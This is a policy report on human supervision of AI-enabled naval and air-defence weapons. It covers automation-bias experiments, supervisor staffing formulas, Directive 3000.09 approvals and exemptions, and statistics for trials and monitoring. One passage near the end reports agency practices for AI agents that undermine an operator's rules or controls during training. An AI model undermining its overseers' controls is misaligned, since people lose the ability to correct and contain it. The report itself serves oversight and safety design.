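The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems with similar automatic functions. Both can identify aircraft and missiles by themselves. Crews can use either system for advice, where it picks out threats for people to engage, or under a veto, where it fires without human action while a person stands by to stop it. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services govern these systems.

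The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that crews have very little time to respond to ballistic missiles. Critics said that the Army's training stressed rote drills over judgment. Crews also remembered Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War, which the Army regarded as a success, although outside analysts later disputed that view.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, an American fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot units misclassified coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and blamed a series of human and machine failures. It found Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software badly suited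 to the mission.

In some of these incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so it recommended the engagement and a person confirmed it. The crew formally made the decision, but years of doctrine and drill had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and switching to semi-automatic mode did not undo that training.

The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. Yet an Aegis ship was responsible for far more deaths. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time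 and had received intelligence of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

Patriot crews needed to doubt the machine more, while the Vincennes crew needed to check their own belief against what the ship's system was showing them. *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a plan for the US Navy, calls the aim "Goldilocks" trust, which avoids both excessive faith in AI and refusal to use it. Training that teaches only suspicion would prepare a crew to avoid the Patriot error but not the Vincennes error.

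A handful of accidents can't show which service's approach is safer without a count of the engagements that each handled correctly. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes shooting, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. It contains a dangerous default of its own, instructing sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct identification signal doesn't arrive. The cases still show that doctrine and training can change the real oversight level without any change to the equipment.

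### What experiments show

Accidents show that people sometimes trust machines when they shouldn't, but not how often. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft that were partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each.

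In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

People who knew least about AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. A half-day introduction to AI could therefore make naval supervisors more credulous than no course at all.

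The experiment can't prove that, because it compared different people rather than following anyone through a course, and few participants had a strong AI background. It also counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the curve shows how much AI influenced people rather than how often it misled them. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, so it was sensible for them to take advice that a trained radar operator would have better grounds to refuse.

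For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, a group closer to a military crew than the participants in the earlier survey. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from that survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
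| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier AI-advised trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of the easier AI-advised trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public sample to follow wrong advice, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of AI. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's test record, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public sample hardly distinguished between the two. This supports telling supervisors exactly how much testing their software has had, and in what conditions.

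The last row of the table probably overstates distrust. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which would give roughly 519 trials with advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so their total seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. They also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust AI.

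The paper presents military education as a likely but unproven reason for the cadets' better judgment. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, including how they were selected. The two surveys took place three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited took part. The test also didn't include errors of omission, fatigue or danger.

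In both experiments, participants identified the aircraft before seeing any advice. A supervisor whose screen shows the label "attack craft" from the start never forms that independent view, so errors could be more common in service than in the experiments. The results give some support to the rule that a supervisor should classify a boat before the software shows its answer.

The US Air Force used working military personnel in its 2025 DASH trials, in which software proposed courses of action to battle managers. The Air Force reported that in the second trial the software answered in under ten seconds and produced about thirty times as many options as people working without it. Speed matters when a missile is on its way, but reading thirty options at twenty seconds each takes ten minutes, and a crew that looks only at the top one has left the decision to the software. To test supervision,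 testers would have to plant bad options among the good ones and count how many the crew accepted.

### Errors that get past the supervisor

Tired or overloaded supervisors can let more AI errors through, even when the software and policy stay the same. In a hypothetical example, an AI system classifies 1,000 objects with 95% accuracy, so 50 labels are wrong. A supervisor who catches 60% of the errors leaves 20 uncorrected, while a tired or overloaded supervisor who catches 30% leaves 35, or 75% more.

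Supervisors also introduce errors by rejecting correct labels. If the alert supervisor wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 correct labels, that adds 19 errors, and the total rises from 20 to 39. At slightly over 3%, the supervisor adds as many errors as they remove. According to the National Academies committee, a human-AI team can outperform a person or a system working alone only if, among other conditions, people make accurate decisions with the system's input.

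More accurate software can make supervision worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an update raises the AI system's accuracy from 95% to 96%, reducing the wrong labels from 50 to 40 per 1,000. If the supervisor relaxes and catches 50% of them instead of 60%, the navy still misses 20 errors, the same number as before. A one-point gain in accuracy may not justify some loss of attention, though an update that doubled the system's margin over random guessing would.

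The 50 errors will cluster in periods of fog, glare or jamming, which confuse the software and the supervisor at the same time, so a monthly average will understate the error rate in the worst hours. Some errors, such as mistaking a tanker for a bulk carrier, are harmless, but mistaking a ferry for a warship is dangerous. A navy should therefore measure how often supervisors catch errors in bad conditions, and how often they catch errors involving the objects it most needs to avoid hitting.

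### How many systems one person can supervise

Staffing starts with fan-out, the number of AI-controlled systems that one person can supervise adequately. The usual formula comes from research in the early 2000s by the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich on people directing several robots:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a system can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to check it and give it new instructions. If one of Nation B's vessels can run alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention (invented figures), the supervisor has time to deal with four others while it runs, making five vessels in total.

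Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied operators of uncrewed aircraft, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting because its operator is busy or hasn't noticed that it needs help:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 2 minutes of waiting per interaction, the result falls from five vessels to three, because 8 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.

Even three vessels is closer to the maximum than to a safe workload. In the first calculation, five vessels need 10 minutes of attention in every 10-minute cycle, so the supervisor has no time to answer the radio or think. Waiting time is also hard to use as an input because it depends on how many vessels the person already supervises. A staff should measure it in trials with two, three and four vessels instead of reusing a figure from a different arrangement.

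The number of vessels one person can supervise also depends on the surroundings. In heavy traffic, a vessel might need attention after 3 minutes instead of 8. With the same interaction and waiting times, the formula gives 1.75, so one person can properly supervise only one vessel. The group needs the most supervisors in the narrowest part of the strait, where the vessels are also easiest to attack.

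The formula assumes that requests arrive one at a time, so it fails in a sudden attack. Suppose all four of Nation B's vessels request permission to fire at once. Under the rules already drafted, each request expires after 45 seconds. If a proper check takes 20 seconds (an invented figure), one supervisor can answer only two requests in time. The other two vessels hold fire, which could leave a tanker undefended.

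Two supervisors could answer all four requests. But the same rules require a second officer's approval when an unidentified craft is between 500 m and 1,000 m from the target. If that applies to every request, the crew has eight checks to make, and each person can finish two in time, so the group would need four qualified people at consoles. A navy that can't provide them should send fewer armed vessels into crowded water, because shortening the check to five seconds would bring back the reflexive answers that the rule was meant to prevent.

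Planners will also face pressure to cut staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps to find targets, to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The saving in finding and processing targets is impressive, but it doesn't show how carefully those 20 people could check each one. CNA's *Addressing AI's Operational Challenges* gives a cautionary example from the US Air Force, where uncrewed aircraft removed the pilot from the cockpit but created more work in maintenance and intelligence, and did not reduce human work overall.

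### Supervisors as handlers

Wood would go further than limiting the number of systems. He would treat supervisors as handlers, who would start working with an AI system while developers are still training it, as a soldier trains with a dog before they deploy. Handlers would learn what data the system was trained on and which mistakes it made, and would try to trick or break it. After a mission, they would help technicians work out what went wrong and have some say in how developers retrained the system.

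Wood proposes this because he thinks familiarity improves supervision more than technical explanation does. Pilots and tank commanders often sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what. He thinks handlers could develop a similar feel for AI, which would help when there is no time to study an explanation. Handlers would answer for what the system does, and they would have the authority and the duty to halt a strike they judged too dangerous. Pairing responsibility with power is the best part of the proposal because it directly addresses the moral crumple zone.

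The comparison with dogs has several limits, some of which Wood acknowledges. A fault in shared software can affect every vessel in the group at once, whereas a dog's mistake is usually limited to one animal on one occasion. Handlers also have to look for different warning signs, because AI systems err through bad data, programming faults or enemy deception rather than fear or excitement. A software update can change an AI system's behaviour overnight, so a handler's year of experience with it may become misleading.

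Familiarity can also lead to too much trust. Patriot crews knew their system well, and its reputation contributed to their overtrust. Wood describes emotional attachment as a related danger, citing a news report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the software rather than the vehicle, so that losing the vehicle doesn't mean losing the partner. This might keep some handlers from taking foolish risks, but it could make them more reluctant to report that the software has become unreliable.

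The idea also faces practical obstacles. A company may train its model years before the navy chooses a supervisor, and may not want sailors in its laboratory. A working dog normally has one handler, but the case for uncrewed vessels depends partly on one person supervising several. No controlled trial has yet shown that handlers catch more AI errors than supervisors with ordinary training. A navy could adopt the cheapest part of the idea immediately by giving every supervisor a few days to make the software fail before taking it to sea.

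### Rules for the task group

The following rules for Nation B's vessels turn these findings into requirements an inspector could check. All the figures are invented, and trial results should replace them.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Systems per supervisor | Three vessels while weapons are off; two once any vessel may ask to fire; one in heavy traffic |
| Watch length | Four hours, with no more than one hour at a console before half an hour of other work |
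| Known failures | Before a first watch, the supervisor works through 60 recorded cases, half of them software errors and half correct labels that look wrong |
| Practice without AI | One session a week with labels and recommendations switched off |
| Software version | A change to classification or firing logic suspends the qualification until the supervisor passes a new test |
| Overrides | Nobody faces a penalty for refusing a recommendation in good faith and recording the reason |

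Four vessels need two supervisors whenever any of them may request permission to fire. If three people rotate through two consoles, each can work for an hour and then take half an hour away from the screen. With each person standing two four-hour watches a day, the four vessels need nine supervisors. The basic fan-out formula would have put one person in charge of all four vessels, for a total of three. The one-hour limit is a compromise, because Mackworth's results suggest changing over every half-hour, which would take four people per watch and twelve in all. In heavy traffic the off-console supervisor would have to return, and even then three people could cover only three vessels. The fourth would have to stay in port or wait in open water.

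The Vincennes is the reason the training includes correct labels that look wrong. A supervisor who sees only software errors in training will learn to always refuse. Instructors should also vary the proportion of errors so that nobody can pass by rejecting half the cases. Some exercises need a threat that the software never reports, because a test containing only recommendations can't reveal errors of omission. Boardman and McNeish want training for everyone involved in deploying and using an AI system, which would include the captain who orders automatic mode and the planner who chooses where to use the system.

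A weekly practice session without AI shows whether supervisors can still identify a boat from its image, course and speed. It reduces efficiency somewhat, and crews should hold it in a simulator or in waters where a mistake is harmless. Each person's score also gives a baseline to compare with their performance using the software. If someone identifies 90% of boats correctly alone but accepts the software's obvious mistakes at the console, the instructor can work on their reliance on the software, since more practice in recognising boats won't help.

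**Software versions.** Car makers can change a car's software without retraining its drivers. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because the controls on its automatic steering might not prevent misuse, and it fixed them with a software update. Kahn and colleagues at CSET note that drivers received an optional written summary and no training or certification. The same study cites research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. A supervisor who moves from the frigate's air-defence aid to Nation B's vessels could do the same.

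Requalification will be a burden if suppliers update their software every month, because two days of training for nine supervisors would take 18 person-days each time. The navy can reduce the burden by exempting changes that don't affect what the system does or shows, and by keeping the old version in service until enough people have qualified on the new one. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with a short briefing before the next watch and a full test within a week.

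Personnel systems are poorly suited to such detailed qualifications. According to CNA, the US Navy and Marine Corps generally treat people of the same occupation and rank as interchangeable, and match individual skills to posts only when doing so is convenient or a high priority. CNA expects human-machine teaming to require near-constant training, which makes lost skill harder to replace. A posting order that specifies a "qualified supervisor" should therefore name the system and version.

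The supervisor's rank also matters. The US Navy created a new group of warrant officers to operate its first carrier-based uncrewed tanker aircraft, which suggests that existing careers didn't fit the job. For armed vessels, the person best at reading the screen may be a junior sailor, who is least able to refuse an impatient commander. The policy should give whoever is on watch the authority to withhold approval, regardless of rank, and require a commander who disagrees to take over the decision under their own name.

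Without protection for overriding the software, supervisors may find it safer to accept its recommendations. If an officer rejects a correct warning and a missile hits a tanker, the log will contain evidence that the software was right, whereas an officer who approves a mistaken recommendation would share the blame with the software. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This might favour an officer who holds fire, but it probably would not help the officer much at an inquiry into a sunken ship.

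The British Post Office scandal shows how badly an institution can treat people who contradict its computers. Faulty accounting software reported missing money, and 736 people who ran local branches were wrongly prosecuted because those in charge found mass theft more believable than a software fault. The software did not use AI, and modern AI is harder to check than an accounting program, which makes the case more troubling for navies.

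The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, lets American pilots report mistakes confidentially, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A navy could do the same for supervisors who report overrides and near misses. Reviewers should judge each decision by what the supervisor could see at the time. They should also examine a sample of approvals as well as refusals, so that supervisors don't attract scrutiny just for disagreeing with the AI.

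The protection should cover a supervisor who made the required checks and approved a recommendation that turned out to be wrong, but not one who was reckless or refused to look at the evidence. If supervisors were protected only when they rejected recommendations, a nervous supervisor would reject all of them, including correct warnings.

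## Testing, approving and monitoring the human-AI team

Before Nation B's armed vessels go to sea, someone has to check that the supervisors and the software can do the job together, and a senior official has to accept the result. Directive 3000.09 sets the US rules for both steps. It requires testing for every weapon it covers, but only some need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials.

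### Two senior approvals

An autonomous weapon that no exemption covers needs approval twice. The Department of Defense requires three officials to agree each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
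| Human role | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interfaces, the doctrine and the training allow that judgment |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions, and engineers have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
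| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

In a large programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the department commits to engineering a product. In smaller programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments don't count. A navy can therefore experiment with an autonomous weapon for years before it needs either approval. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, said the directive does not cover this science and technology phase.

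Past decisions offer little guidance. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. When campaigners asked about the record in January 2023, the department said it couldn't comment on specific weapons. Most weapons with autonomous functions therefore seem to have entered service through an exemption or without reaching formal development, though some may have received a waiver.

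### The exemptions, applied to the task group

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous ones;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets;
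- autonomous weapons that apply only nonlethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

An exempt weapon still has to pass the directive's tests. The programme should also document why it is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. If all three nations followed the American rules, the task group's weapons would come out roughly like this:

| Use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
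| The frigate's aid fires at incoming missiles while an officer can stop it | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against materiel |
| The same mode fires at crewed boats | Probably | The exemption covers only materiel, and these boats carry people |
| Nation B's vessels fire only at boats that a supervisor has approved | No, unless they also have an autonomous mode that needs review | Semi-autonomous |
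| A vessel shoots down drones that attack it, while a supervisor can stop it | No | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel against materiel |
| A vessel attacks any fast boat in a set area after its link fails | Yes | It selects targets itself and nobody can intervene |

The frigate's case is less secure than it looks, because a weapon counts as supervised only if a person can stop it in time. If the crew can't destroy an interceptor in flight, the officer facing the 900 m/s missile can stop only the next shot. Reviewers might accept this because nobody is aboard the missile. The exemption document should still state what the officer can stop and by when, rather than just call the mode "supervised".

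The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is very broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He also noted that enemy tanks are equipment but usually have people inside. If Nation B sent a vessel close to a hostile flotilla, it could describe nearly any shot the vessel then fired as self-defence. National policy could close this gap by limiting the exemption to defence against uncrewed attackers that are approaching the vessel.

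Since 2023 the directive has also allowed a weapon defending crewed platforms or staffed installations to be in a different place from its supervisor. Breaking Defense takes this to mean that the weapon may keep firing if the network fails and nobody is on site. Firing under those conditions is hard to reconcile with calling the weapon operator-supervised. The task group's ten-second limit on a silent link avoids this problem.

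### Changes that need a new approval

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. Adding an autonomous mode to a weapon that never had one also requires review, unless an exemption applies.

The directive says the changes must "substantially differ" but gives no threshold. The approval should therefore define its scope in terms an inspector can check: software version, types of target, traffic density, weather limits, and known forms of jamming and decoy. A vessel approved for open ocean would then clearly need another review before entering the strait, even if its software had not changed.

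Small updates can also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten updates changes 2% of the labels that the software gives to a standard set of recordings. No single update looks substantial, but by the tenth as many as a fifth of the labels could differ from those the officials saw. Engineers should compare each new version with the approved one as well as with its predecessor.

### A missing gate in ordinary procurement

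The frigate's aid and most of the vessels' modes are exempt, so ordinary procurement has to catch their faults. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They took a hypothetical programme through the planning documents the pathway requires. Its software would combine images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. For comparison, they did the same with conventional flight-planning software.

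One assessment rated official guidance as explicit, partial or absent on five concerns. For the targeting software, the guidance on testing was explicit, but only with supplementary material from the Pentagon's AI office. The guidance was partial on data, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. The same guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner.

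The pathway has no document dedicated to human oversight and no fixed check, before a programme moves from planning to building, that people will be able to supervise and override the system. Lugo and Davis found many principles elsewhere in Pentagon policy, but whether a programme applies them depends on its staff. They propose an AI branch of the pathway that would require planning documents to cover oversight and give reviewers set criteria for judging it.

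The study can't show what happens in real programmes because one analyst did all the rating, the programme was invented, and the study stopped at the planning phase. Its list of principal documents also omits Directive 3000.09, whose interface and training requirements would apply if the targeting software were part of a weapon. The policy gap matters most for a separate decision-support system, which the directive doesn't cover.

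A navy could adopt the proposal without waiting for the Pentagon. It could require a short oversight plan that lists each function's oversight level, the mandatory human-AI interactions, the number of systems each person supervises and the results a trial must achieve. Officials would release money to build a system only after approving its plan, and would check the trial results against the plan before fielding the system.

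### Why the team needs its own test

Measuring how often a human-AI team makes mistakes requires testing the software and its supervisors together. A supplier can test the software alone and a school can test the supervisors alone, but multiplying the two error rates is misleading because it assumes the errors are independent. In a hypothetical example, the software mislabels 2% of boats, and supervisors working without it mislabel 10%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 0.2% of boats. But fog can confuse both at once, and a supervisor who sees the software's label may rely on it. If supervisors miss 60% of the software's mistakes, the team is wrong about 1.2% of boats, six times as many.

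Software failures combined with human error in two accidents during US Navy trials off California in 2025, a person familiar with the incidents told Reuters. In July, Reuters reported the following month, an uncrewed boat stalled, and another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Some weeks earlier, an uncrewed vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but survived. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the vessels' own systems and external autonomy software.

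That explanation comes from an anonymous source, and two accidents are too few to show how often such vessels fail. They do suggest that a trial should include people like the captain of a towing boat, who never sits at a supervisor's console but can be hurt by a command sent from one. A team test should therefore cover launch, towing, refuelling and recovery, with a physical lock on the engine whenever people are alongside.

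### Designing the trial

Suppose Nation B has twelve supervisors available for a trial. The testers vary the weather (clear or foggy), the link (steady or failing) and the pace (slow or rushed), and each supervisor answers 25 requests to fire in each of the eight combinations. On average, one request in ten contains an error that the testers have planted, such as a fishing boat labelled as an attack craft. The trial produces 2,400 answers, 240 of them to requests with planted errors, or 30 in each combination.

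An attentive supervisor has to be able to detect the planted errors from the information on the console. If the picture shows only a grey smear, refusing the request shows caution but not skill. Testers should make the link fail in several ways, because a three-second delay, a frozen picture and total silence call for different responses. To create time pressure, they can send several requests at once and let them expire as they would at sea.

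The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", so a separate group should try to beat the crew. The group might jam one vessel to draw attention away from another, or sail a decoy among the fishing boats. It can change its methods when the crew learns to spot them, which a scripted test cannot do.

The testers should record at least these measures (the pass marks are invented):

| Measure | Calculation | Pass mark |
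|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Planted wrong requests refused ÷ all planted wrong requests | 90% in every combination |
| Wrong overrides | Correct requests refused ÷ all correct requests | Under 5% |
| Time to intervene | From the first visible sign of trouble until the weapon is safe | 8 seconds or less in 19 of 20 attempts |
| Missed threats found | Threats found by the supervisor ÷ threats that the software failed to report | 70% |
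| Expired requests | Requests that nobody answered in time ÷ all requests | Under 2% |

The first two measures should be assessed together, because a supervisor who refuses every request catches every error but also blocks every valid request. Requirements for intervention time should limit the slow cases as well as the average. If supervisors usually stop a weapon in four seconds but take fifteen in one case out of twenty, the average is still under five seconds, even though the slow cases could be fatal.

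Even this trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the supervisors catch 27 of the 30 errors in one combination, they have reached 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. The range could be wider because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other.

The supervisors will also learn to expect mistakes if one request in ten is wrong in testing, whereas at sea the rate may be one in a thousand. Some sessions should therefore last a full four-hour watch with a single error near the end, though each of these sessions yields only one result. The same supervisors should do other sessions without the software, to show whether it helps them.

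### What a clean record proves

A wrong engagement should be so rare that a trial of this size may contain none. If the true chance of a wrong engagement is *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that the test hasn't ruled out is the value of *p* at which this equals 0.05. When *n* is large, that value is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

| Runs without a wrong engagement | Upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence |
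|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

If 300 test runs produce no wrong engagements, they show only that the rate of wrong engagements is probably below about 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, 300 runs would all be clean no more than about one time in twenty. A 1% rate is not reassuring for a weapon, because it would give an 87% chance of at least one wrong engagement in a campaign of 200 engagements.

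If one run ends in a wrong engagement, the navy would need more runs, about 475 in total, to show a rate below 1%. If the engineers then correct the fault, that creates a new version of the software, and strictly the count starts again from zero.

At ten live runs a day, 3,000 runs would take 300 days, so most navies will rely on simulation. A computer can produce 3,000 runs overnight, but they may not be independent. If they are slight variations on 30 scenarios, they could provide little more evidence than 30 runs, and the upper limit goes back up to about 10%. A simulator also leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of, such as sun glare on wet canvas or a fisherman waving a pole.

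The result is weaker still against an enemy, because the calculation is valid only if the test situations resemble those at sea, and an enemy looks for situations in which the software fails. Suppose one pattern of deck cargo makes the software mistake a civilian boat for an attack craft, and the pattern occurs once in every 10,000 encounters. A test of 3,000 runs would probably miss it, but an enemy who discovered it could load fifty civilian boats that way.

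Simulation is still the best way to find faults cheaply, provided the navy checks the results against live trials. Testers could run the same 50 scenarios in the simulator and at sea, then examine every case in which the crew or software behaved differently, so that the live runs test the simulator as well as the weapon.

Another reason to limit what a weapon may do is that a low rate is then easier to prove statistically. A navy can't prove a 0.01% rate for every boat in every strait, but it might come close for missiles approaching faster than 780 m/s within one arc of sky, because far fewer harmless objects fit that description.

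### Official test methods

By early December, no American standard methods for testing AI in national security appeared to have become public under the White House memorandum of June 2026, though Nations B and C might hope to copy them. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluation.

The methods may exist unpublished. The agencies had to submit them to two White House officials for review before any publication, at "appropriate classification levels". The Pentagon was to act through the director of the National Security Agency, and the order mentions high-security AI systems, so the methods may deal more with protecting models from tampering than with supervisors who approve too quickly. Until they are published, a policy staff can start from the Pentagon AI office's existing guidance, which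 Lugo and Davis found useful for setting pass marks for software whose behaviour varies and for describing the conditions in which it works.

### Records and retesting after an update

Software can change within a week of its approval, so the navy needs to know which version each vessel is running. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. Software teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. The department's components must set performance benchmarks for each AI capability, check them before deployment and monitor them in operation.

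The record-keeping rule concerns AI that helps to write or test software, not the model inside a weapon. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to link a released system to the data, model weights and settings behind it. Without that link, investigators may be unable to tell whether a wrong engagement came from a coding fault, poisoned training data or an outside component. A navy should keep one record per release that covers the code, data, model weights, settings and outside components, and use the release number as the software version in the vessel's log.

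Directive 3000.09 requires further testing of changes made after the initial operational tests, to check that critical safety features still work. It requires separate tests for each new "operating state", such as patrolling with a failed camera, and may require a new operational test of the whole system when the way it moves between states changes. For example, an update might let a vessel go from "link lost" straight to "firing" after a brief reconnection. Both states existed before, but the new transition could bypass the supervisor's check.

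An invented schedule for Nation B's vessels might look like this:

| Change | Minimum retest | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Map or display colours, with no effect on labels or firing | Automatic checks and one supervisor's trial | Engineering officer |
| Retrained classifier | Old and new versions on the same 5,000 recordings, then a trial with planted errors | Test authority |
| Firing logic, or a new route between modes | Whole-system trial at sea | The officials who approved fielding |
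| Urgent security fix | Automatic checks at once and a full retest within a week | Captain, for seven days |

Testing the old and new versions of a classifier on the same recordings can reveal that the most dangerous errors have become more common even though the overall score has improved. For example, the new version might make 200 errors where the old one made 250, but mislabel 16 fishing boats as attack craft instead of 4. The test authority should therefore set a separate limit for errors that could lead to a wrong engagement.

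The need for speed conflicts with the need to retest. The directive requires developers to show that they can reprogram a system rapidly, which is sensible because an enemy's new decoy may make last month's software useless. A navy can save time by preparing the recordings, the simulator and a pool of supervisors in advance. Treating a retrained model as a routine update also saves time, but it is an example of what Lugo and Davis call "procedural flattening".

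### Monitoring, incidents and suspension

A weapon's performance can decline even if its software stays the same, because its surroundings change. Engagements are too rare to reveal this, but a vessel classifies boats all day, so the navy can track how often supervisors correct its labels. Suppose they normally correct 5%, then correct 40 of the next 500 instead of the expected 25. A rise that large would seldom happen by chance. The navy should find out what has changed, such as a new type of fishing boat or salt on the lens, and should also look into a fall in corrections.

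The policy should define an incident broadly enough to include near misses. A useful list would be:

- any wrong engagement, or a request to fire at a protected or friendly vessel;
- any action outside the authorised limits, even a harmless one;
- a stop command that a vessel obeyed late or not at all;
- a display that showed something different from what the software was doing.

The crew would report each incident within an hour, preserve the logs and leave the software unchanged until an investigator has a copy. The supplier should have a named contact and a deadline for its response, because an investigation can stall when different companies built different parts of the system.

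ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that three US agencies issued in October 2026 for cases in which AI agents undermine an operator's rules or controls during training and evaluation. They include shutting down the behaviour, notifying the government, and confirming that the problem is contained before agents resume work. The agencies wrote the practices for AI developers, but a check before restart also suits crews with weapons. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. An armed vessel therefore needs some automatic limits, such as a maximum number of shots before a person must approve more.

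Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring after fielding but doesn't name anyone who must suspend a weapon when monitoring reveals a fault. The navy should name someone at each level. A supervisor could suspend one vessel's authority to fire, the commodore could suspend it for the whole group, and the ministry's test authority could withdraw a software version from every ship. Anyone imposing a suspension would have to record a reason but wouldn't need proof. Lifting it would require evidence and the agreement of someone who wasn't under pressure to return the weapon to service.

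Suspending a system has drawbacks, especially if a tanker depends on the vessel. Each system should have a tested fallback, such as the previous software version or a mode that requires approval for every shot. Without one, a commander will be tempted to explain away a fault instead of suspending the system.

### When delay is the greater risk

These tests take time, and an enemy may attack before they are finished. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed this problem in a memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If another service or agency has cleared a component, use or test result, approvers must use that work to speed up their own decision. They must issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and legal reviews should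 take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need.

According to the department's press release, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, services may skip a repeat safety review only for the same system, configuration and use, and only if no material change has created a new risk. The memo does not change the rules for using counter-drone systems in operations or authorise compromises to public safety.

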